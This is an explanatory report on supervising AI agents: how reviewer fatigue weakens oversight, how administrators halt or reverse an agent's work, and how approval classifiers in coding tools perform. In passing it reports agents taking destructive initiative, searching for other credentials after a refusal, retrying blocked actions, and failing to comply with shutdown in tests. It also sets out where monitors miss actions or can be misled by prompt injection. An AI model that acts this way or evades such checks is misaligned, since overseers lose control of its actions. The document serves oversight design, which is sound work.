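The evidence so far concerns attention, which a person can recover after a rest, but skill is harder to restore. In Bainbridge's account of the irony of automation, physical skills decay without practice, people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and operators who only monitor a machine lack a current sense of the process. She noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in during an emergency has no time for this, even though emergencies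 require more skill than usual. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's action, a person needs expertise in the task, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it. People build these abilities by doing the work that they now hand over to the agent, and beginners may never acquire them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and developers train agents on those approvals. The agents would then produce more such summaries, weakening review further.

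This is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites concerns people who use AI to write, search or make decisions, not people who supervise agents over months or years. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that programmers become worse at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic's tester study doesn't show this either, since it measured a decline within a session rather than a loss of skill. The argument is plausible, and Bainbridge's reasoning supports it, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is in people who supervise agents.

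Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They partly accept that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can replace rest for a tired reviewer.

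Their remedies cover both the software and the workplace:

- Developers can add friction at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- They can reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together.
- Organisations can track warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
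- They can have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, and train them to notice when their attention is fading.
- They can limit the length of sessions and rotate people between tasks.
- They can assign qualified people to oversight and stop rewarding them for the volume they approve.

Support for these measures comes mostly from older research on automation and on AI-assisted decisions. Bainbridge suggested regular practice long ago, with operators taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or training on a simulator if that was impractical. Friction addresses automation bias most directly, but early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Yan's results raise doubts about only reducing the number of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, and they present no test of the combination on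 people supervising agents.

Another of their proposals would at least let an organisation measure its own *h*. The organisation plants known errors in an agent's output and counts how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A team that misses too many can take a break, rotate or retrain. A useful estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 3 of 20 planted commands, the estimate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%.

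Planting errors to test reviewers carries risks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers can become workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than the job. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. An organisation could reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some prompts are tests, and telling them afterwards which ones were, so that they don't mistake planted errors for the agent's own.

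## What must an administrator be able to do to stop or undo an agent's work?

In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an administrator also needs ways to intervene after an agent has started acting. The table lists the main ones, from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | What it stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The tool call that is waiting for approval | The agent, which may try another route |
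| Pause the agent | New steps by that agent | Commands it has already sent, and other agents it has started |
| Narrow its permissions | Future actions of the kinds removed | Everything it may still do |
| Withdraw its credentials | New requests that need those credentials | Jobs that a service has already accepted, and work on local files |
| End its processes | The agent's programs on that computer | Jobs on other computers, and programs set to restart automatically |
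| Isolate the affected system | Traffic between that system and the rest of the network | Programs already running inside it |
| Restore earlier data | Nothing, but it can bring back what the agent destroyed | Any agent that is still active |

Refusing an action does not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal in another way. After a login error, for example, one agent began searching for other credentials.

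An administrator can narrow an agent's permissions while letting useful work continue, for example by allowing it to keep reading files but no longer delete them. Some coding tools let an organisation set such limits for a whole project. Changing the limits while an agent is working is harder. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, recalls asking a senior banker whether this was possible. The banker called it a difficult question that needed further analysis.

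Restoration has to come last, because an agent that is still running can delete the restored files again. Restoring from a backup can also destroy other people's work. If the backup dates from midnight and the deletion began at three in the afternoon, restoring everything erases the work everyone did in between. Restoring only the deleted files avoids this, but the administrator then needs a reliable list of them.

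### A bulk deletion with two subordinate agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old exports out of the company's cloud storage, and the agent selects 60,000 files that people still need. It submits 30,000 of them to the storage service as one bulk job, which the service runs on its own computers at 50 files a second. At the same time, it splits the other 30,000 evenly between two subordinate agents, each of which deletes 5 files a second by sending a stream of small requests. All three agents use the same access key, a secret code that the service accepts as proof of permission.

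After two minutes, the user notices the mistake and closes the conversation with the first agent. That agent can make no more requests, but it has already handed all the work to the service and the subordinate agents. The service has its list and can continue without the first agent. The subordinates have their own conversations and often run as separate processes. Some software ends subordinate agents along with the agent that started them, but if this software doesn't, they keep working through their lists.

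The administrator steps in after four minutes, when 14,400 files have gone. How many more follow depends on what the administrator does.

| Action at four minutes | Files deleted in the end |
|---|---|
| None, beyond the closed conversation | 60,000 |
| End the subordinates' processes | 32,400 |
| Withdraw the key, if the service checks keys only when it accepts a job | 32,400 |
| Withdraw the key, if the service also checks keys during a job | 14,400 |
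| Withdraw the key and cancel the bulk job | 14,400 |

Withdrawing the key can stop the subordinates because the service checks it each time they make a request. The administrator doesn't have to find them or even know that they exist. This can fail if the agents have exchanged the key for a temporary pass that is still valid, perhaps for another hour. Withdrawing the key is less certain to stop the bulk job, so the safest course is to cancel the job at the service as well.

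But withdrawing a shared key also stops anything else that uses it, such as the company's nightly backup. The service's log also shows the same key for every deletion, so nobody can tell which agent deleted what. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should keep a central list of these identities. An agent's permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on.

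If each agent has a separate key, the administrator has to withdraw all three. A company can avoid this by issuing the subordinates' keys under the first agent's key, so that withdrawing the first cancels the others. But IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well when agents create further agents, so an administrator should check that a product supports this before relying on it.

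### What makes a stop effective

The stop must work without the agent's cooperation. If a user types "stop", the model has to interpret the message like any other text. The agent may not read it until the current command finishes, or may think it applies to only one folder. A prompt injection may have told the agent to ignore it. In some laboratory tests, models have failed to comply with shutdown. For reasons like these, IMDA prefers controls built into the surrounding system over instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

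Many products already have a suitable place for a control that stops an agent's requests. In the Model Context Protocol, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe in *Systematization of Knowledge*, the model never contacts a service directly. The application that runs the model receives each request, such as "Delete File", and can hold it until a person or a policy approves it. This control can't recall a request that the application has already passed on, so the administrator also needs a control at the service.

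The agent must also be unable to undo the stop. An agent that can create new access keys could replace the one it lost, and an agent with an administrator's account could restart its own processes. IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Separate hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, whether the cause is faulty reasoning or an attack. The case study includes no test results, and such limits can't block a mistaken payment that falls within them.

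Someone also has to be available to respond. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. This blocks actions that need approval while the administrator is asleep, but it doesn't stop a job that is already running.

An organisation can find many of these gaps in advance. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts through messaging apps, IMDA advises organisations to test before deployment that restrictions hold by attempting forbidden actions. An administrator could practise stopping an agent in the same way, by having it start a harmless bulk job with two subordinate agents, then applying each intervention in turn and checking what is still running.

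### When an abrupt stop does harm

An administrator can safely stop the bulk deletion immediately because the files don't depend on each other. If the agent is killed after deleting 14,400 files, the remaining 45,600 stay intact.

Other work has steps that depend on one another. To record the move of 500 boxes between two warehouses, an agent might subtract 500 from the first warehouse's stock and then add 500 to the second's. If the administrator ends the agent's process between those steps, 500 boxes disappear from the company's records. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, which groups changes so that either all or none take effect. This works only if the agent, or the tool it uses, put both changes in the same transaction.

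Stopping an agent can also leave it unclear whether its last action went through. If an agent sends a payment and the administrator cuts its connection before the confirmation arrives, the agent's notes still list the bill as unpaid. An agent that later resumes from those notes may pay it again.

For linked steps, a better stop lets the current group finish, or reverses it, and then prevents the next group from starting. In the deletion case, the agent would delete 60 more files for every second of that delay. Administrators therefore need both this kind of stop and an immediate one, and should decide beforehand which suits each task, since there may be no time to decide during an emergency.

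### What the administrator needs to know

To decide whether to stop the deletion, the administrator needs five pieces of information:

- the action itself, which here means the bulk job, the subordinates' requests and the files they cover
- its reach, such as which teams use those files
- whether anyone can reverse it, for instance because the service keeps deleted files for 30 days
- what the user authorised, in the user's own words
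- what has happened so far, from a record that the agent cannot edit.

If an agent's job could destroy files that can't be recovered, and stopping it does no damage, it makes sense for the administrator to stop the job first and ask the user afterwards, because a false alarm only delays the work.

IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complicated commands in plain language. For a command that backs up a database, it tells the user where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This explanation is much easier to judge than the command, but it doesn't mention that a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first, because the file name contains only the date. If data had disappeared between the two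 backups, a damaged copy would replace a good one. A short explanation should therefore come with independent checks by the software of what the command will affect and whether it can be undone.

The record of past actions also needs to be independent of the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports several small errors that people missed when using a web-browsing agent. In one case, the log listed three items as added to an online pizza order, and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart showed only two. A log can be wrong without any intent to deceive if it records what the agent tried to do rather than what happened. For the bulk deletion, the storage service's own log is better evidence than the agent's account. The organisation should keep that log where the agent has no permission to write, because an agent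 that can delete files may be able to delete logs.

### Studies of interfaces for supervising agents

Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them find its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser and take over at any time. One task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and 10 of 12 attempts still produced a wrong result. Participants found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

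The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An administrator could make the same mistake with the bulk deletion. Listing the files, sorting them by age and dividing up the work all look sensible if nobody checks which files are on the list.

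In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants, but a company that judged the interface by speed or user confidence would have overrated it.

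Other researchers are working on longer tasks and larger numbers of agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and steering many long-running agents. In its user study, the interface seemed to make the agents' activity easier to follow, but the participants were few and similar to one another, and the paper leaves experiments with live steering to future work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as departing from an instruction, and point to evidence that the user can verify. A monitor that could do this would help an administrator compare an agent's actions with what the user authorised. None of these studies measured whether a person could stop an agent in time.

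### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers, which develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
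- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. A much more specific rule applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some policing, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from this rule.

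A stop button that closed the first conversation but let the deletion continue would hardly bring the system to a halt in a safe state. But Article 14 doesn't mention subordinate agents, credentials or jobs running on other companies' computers, so it's open to argument how far the stop must reach. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, is clearer about whether control may depend on the agent's cooperation. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". It also calls for overseers to have the competence, training and authority for the role.

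The article covers AI systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, access to education and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that tidies a company's files generally would not.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for the Annex III uses as 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. The date for regulated products is 2 August 2028.

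Singapore's guidance is voluntary, but it covers agents of any kind and gives more practical detail. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May 2026 update added advice and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias. IMDA asks organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Reviewers can look at minor alerts later, a more serious alert should halt the agent until someone has assessed it, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting down the agent and switching to a fallback. Organisations should also prevent anyone from deleting records of failures.

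Singapore's document would help an administrator facing the bulk deletion more than the EU's would, because it covers agent identities, expiring permissions and refusal by default. But the EU's text will be enforceable, and its requirement for a safe halt addresses a danger that IMDA's advice on taking agents offline doesn't spell out.

### Responsibility without control

An organisation can give someone the job of overseeing an agent without giving them the power to control it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, the nearest human operator may take the blame even though they had little control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

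One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early news reports still blamed human error.

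Elish sees a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. In that case, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She concludes that people are most likely to blame the operator immediately after a highly publicised accident. This gives organisations another reason to keep a record that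 nobody involved can alter, and to examine it before blaming anyone.

Given Anthropic's tester study, an organisation that relies on approval prompts should expect its staff to miss many dangerous commands. If it blames whoever clicked "approve", it is punishing one person for a failure that the design made likely. An administrator is in a similar position if the only control available closes the first conversation.

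The AI Act's recital would give overseers real authority, but the law could also expose them to blame. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. IMDA suggests that reviewers justify high-risk decisions in writing. This may make a reviewer think harder, but it also creates a signed statement that others can hold against them. Asking for one is fair only if the reviewer saw everything the action would affect and had a working way to stop it.

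## How do working systems divide decisions between automated checks and people?

Because people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, several companies now leave routine approvals to a separate monitor and involve a person only in certain cases. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that when auto mode launched in March 2026, it was available only on Team plans and an administrator had to approve its use. In August, it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to new sessions in most Claude apps the following week.

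### One tool call in auto mode

In the branch example, the agent asks to run a command that deletes branches on the shared server. Anthropic describes several checks between that request and the deletion.

The software first compares the command with fixed permission rules. Tools that only read or search files always run, because they can't change anything. Users can also allow particular commands in advance, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

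File edits inside the project's own folder go ahead without further review, since the user can inspect and reverse them through the project's version history. A command to delete branches on a server isn't such an edit, so it goes to the classifier, the model that stands in for the user. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word answer. The command runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, a slower check reasons about the same material before deciding.

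The slower check should block this deletion. Its instructions tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server. They also tell it to judge an action by its effects. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. After a command runs, another program scans the output for prompt injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

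Fixed permission rules alone can't enforce every restriction developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules that developers had written in prose for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated analysis found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators supported only about a third of such matches. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because whether a commit breaks that rule depends on what the files contain.

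### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary because it could mislead the classifier with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It withholds tool results because they may contain prompt injections. Suppose a web page contains instructions to send out a file of passwords, and the agent tries to follow them. The classifier can block this without having read the page, because nothing the user wrote called for sending passwords anywhere.

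Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's commentary and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching an agent that took too much initiative. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

This separation makes the classifier a separate monitor rather than a form of self-monitoring, even when the same model serves as both agent and classifier. The action doesn't appear as the classifier's own earlier reply, so the cue that seems to cause self-attribution bias is missing. The agent and classifier may still share gaps in knowledge.

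Withholding tool results from the classifier also makes some actions harder to check. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since had the surrounding software give the classifier some facts directly. These include the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and whether the destination is public before the agent publishes code.

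According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent. This file often comes with the project, so whoever wrote it may influence the classifier as well as the agent. Anthropic's system does ignore any auto mode settings stored in the project's folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise use them to grant itself permissions directly.

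*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security firm Dreadnode, tested how much context such a monitor needs. It used 4,897 tool calls from agents that were testing computer systems for weaknesses. Five professional testers labeled each call as inside or outside the limits the user had set. When eight models judged the calls using only a general policy, seven of them caught almost no violations. When they also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

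Further context had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran auto mode's classifier at launch, caught 81% of violations when it saw only the request. When it also saw the agent's earlier tool calls, it caught 43% but raised fewer false alarms. Auto mode's classifier sees much the same material but has different instructions, so the 43% isn't an estimate of its performance. The experiment also included no attempts to deceive the judge, and Anthropic withholds information mainly because of such attempts.

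### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, from its own tests:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of excess initiative | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

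The slower check reviews only the actions the filter flagged, so it can release actions but never catch ones the filter missed. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, but also about 5 of the 52 dangerous ones.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for excess initiative could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes any excess initiative that nobody noticed. Those unnoticed cases might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

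In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent prepares a force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats "clean up" as permission for it. It can make the same mistake when the user approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that improved results overall.

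Safety models differ in how well they account for authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether a model changes its verdict when only the authorisation for an operation changes. On one set of 24 pairs of cases, the three models tested judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 pairs.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that planted artificial attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the changes also improved detection of attacks Anthropic had not seen.

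Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The result is evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it is little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

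### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer route, not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks the branch deletion, for instance, the agent might delete only the user's own copies or ask which branches the user meant. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending a long job.

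After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the software ends the process.

These limits matter because an agent can try again after a refusal. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts, and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried up to three versions of the same action would get one through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that is trying to help may comply with the refusal. But an agent that keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the classifier's error rate suggests.

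### Checks on subordinate agents

When an agent hands work to a subordinate agent, the classifier checks the assignment before the subordinate starts. The subordinate's conversation begins with the first agent's instruction, where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier given only that conversation would treat "delete these branches" as an order from the user. The classifier instead checks the assignment in the original conversation, where it can compare the assignment with what the user wrote.

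When the subordinate finishes, the classifier reviews its actions again, because something the subordinate read may have redirected it. If this review finds a problem, the first agent receives the results with a warning attached. The warning may stop the first agent from acting on bad results, but it can't undo what the subordinate has already done.

### Administrators' settings and absolute prohibitions

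Anthropic gives administrators several ways to set limits:

| Setting | Effect in auto mode | Can the user's request override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule: deny | Blocks any command that matches a pattern | No |
| Permission rule: ask | Always shows a person a prompt | No |
| Hard denial, written in prose | The classifier blocks whatever fits the description | No |
| Soft denial, written in prose | The classifier blocks it unless an exception applies | Yes, if the user names the exact action |

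Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't override the soft denial of force-pushing, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Both kinds of absolute prohibition have gaps. A hard denial allows no exceptions, but a model may fail to recognise that an action fits the description. A permission rule always blocks a matching command, but the agent may achieve the same result with a command that doesn't match. An organisation that cares about a limit would do well to set both, and to remove the access the agent would need to exceed it.

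Some details of Claude Code's rules are easy to get wrong. If an administrator writes a new list of hard denials and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults, the built-in rule against sending data out no longer applies. Individual developers can't remove the organisation's rules, but they can add exceptions that override its soft denials. An instruction such as "don't push until I review" may also be lost in a long session, because Claude Code shortens old conversations and may drop the message.

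Administrators can turn auto mode off, and sessions on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval by default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists a few actions that no mode approves automatically, even with all other checks off, including commands that delete certain critical folders.

Anthropic keeps changing the classifier's default rules, so the March error rates describe an older version. In March, the block rules covered direct pushes to a project's main branch. The current version allows pushes to any branch of the project the user is working in, but the classifier judges case by case when a branch's name suggests that a push would publish or deploy the code. The classifier still blocks force-pushes.

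### What would a person add to the classifier?

Anthropic's study had 1,053 testers and the classifier judge the same dangerous commands, so the results show how often both missed the same one. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's published figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and the person had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 937, or 89.0%, so the person would have added about half a percentage point.

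The testers added less to the classifier than they would have if their misses had been independent of its misses. The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If those misses had been independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands, and together they would have stopped 90.5%. But the testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

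The result is far worse if the classifier refers every refusal to a person who has the final say. The testers would have seen 937 dangerous commands and approved 800. Only 137, or 13.0%, would have stayed blocked, slightly fewer than the testers blocked without any classifier. This is a good reason to return refusals to the agent, as auto mode does, instead of turning each one into an approval prompt.

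A rested person who saw only a few cases might do much better than these testers, who were working through a stream of routine prompts. Yan's experiment casts some doubt on this, since people who saw fewer prompts were no more careful. But even a perfect reviewer who saw only the classifier's refusals could do no more than keep the 937 commands blocked. A reviewer who also caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed would raise the share blocked to about 94.5%, but would have to find them among all the harmless actions it let through.

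### How Cursor and OpenAI divide the work

Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) have similar features, both called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, and *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes Cursor's.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
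|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without a model's review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, narrow allowed commands | Whatever the sandbox permits | Allowed commands and actions in the sandbox |
| What the reviewer can see | User's messages, tool calls, some facts from the software | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | The action, the user's request and files in the workspace |
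| What triggers a stop | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | No fixed limit published |
| Published miss rate for excess initiative | 17% (real cases) | 9.7% (artificial cases) | None |

Codex relies more on its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The reviewer checks an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 prompts.

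The reviewer is not shown what the agent does inside the sandbox, so if the sandbox permits too much, the reviewer may have nothing to review. For example, if an administrator gives the agent write access to a folder of shared files, the agent may be able to delete them without triggering a review.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex users can overrule a refusal by selecting one refused action and approving a single retry. The reviewer receives this approval but can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users permit such an action. This approval is clearer consent than a general remark earlier in the conversation because it applies to one exact action.

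Cursor's reviewer can open files in the workspace before deciding, which helps when a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly to find inconsistent verdicts. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

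OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers can check facts that Anthropic's classifier has no access to, but this exposes them to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. Anthropic paid for that evaluation, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

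The other figures come from the companies that sell the products. The two published miss rates are not comparable, because OpenAI's artificial cases may be easier or harder than the actions Anthropic collected from real sessions. Cursor's figures measure how rarely its reviewer interrupts people, not how many dangerous actions it catches. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

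### Research designs that call in a person

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes a design in which verified tool calls run automatically and people review only the blocks that the system escalates. As in auto mode, a second model re-examines whatever the first one flags. One pair of models stopped about 92% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 1.9% to 6.7% of harmless ones. The attackers in the test didn't know about the monitor or adapt to it, so a determined attacker might do better.

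People reviewing blocked calls in this design would still see mostly false alarms. Ge calculates that if 1% of calls are attacks, only 22.7% of the calls blocked by the best single model run on local computers would be real attacks.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that try again after a refusal. The system records what a blocked action would have done and to what, so it can recognise a later attempt at the same thing with different wording or another tool. For example, if an agent was blocked from deleting a folder with one command and then wrote a script to delete it, the system would treat the script as a repeat attempt. Auto mode counts refusals, but Anthropic's description mentions no comparable record of what the agent was trying to do.

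ClawSentry applies fixed rules first, then a model, and finally a second model that can gather evidence but can't change anything. Only 13.8% of the volume that the fixed rules handled went on to a model. On one set of tests with malicious add-ons, attacks succeeded 9% to 15% of the time with ClawSentry, compared with 34% to 50% without it. A human operator can halt the session if a review of completed actions reveals a problem, but these figures measure the automated checks, not whether an operator would notice a problem and act in time.

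### Should a model be allowed to approve actions?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must confirm what they want an agent to do. Their best argument is that a request often leaves out information that no model can infer, however capable. For example, a user who asks an agent to fix a bug may not mention that one database is off limits. They also point out that a prompt injection that works on the agent may also work on the model guarding it. They prefer limits that the user states directly, such as "only read files in this folder", because a program can enforce them without interpreting the user's intentions.

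Auto mode's typical miss supports the argument about missing information. The classifier can recognize a force-push as dangerous, but it can only infer whether the user meant "clean up the PR" to include one. The user could settle that with one answer.

Their evidence from industry is weaker. They surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that used a model to check actions against the user's request. They took this as a sign that companies had found human participation more reliable. But they discussed Claude Code, whose auto mode had been making this check since March, and OpenAI released its version in late April. These products keep fixed rules and still hand decisions to a person after repeated refusals, but the count no longer shows that the industry has rejected automated judgement.

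Automated approval can be justified even if models don't understand users better than users understand themselves, because people don't always use what they know. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a clearly dangerous command. Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the checks, so for some users the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

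Wang, Li and Tian accept that current approval prompts work badly but want to redesign them. They cite browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers made them clearer and less frequent. Redesigned prompts could still work better than the ones in Anthropic's study, which tested ordinary permission prompts. A question such as "Should I delete the copies on the shared server too?" might get a more careful answer than a request to approve a line of code.

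They also suggest that models could draft permissions for users to edit, citing a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But if people approve most dangerous commands, a model that accurately predicts their approvals will recommend approving those commands too.

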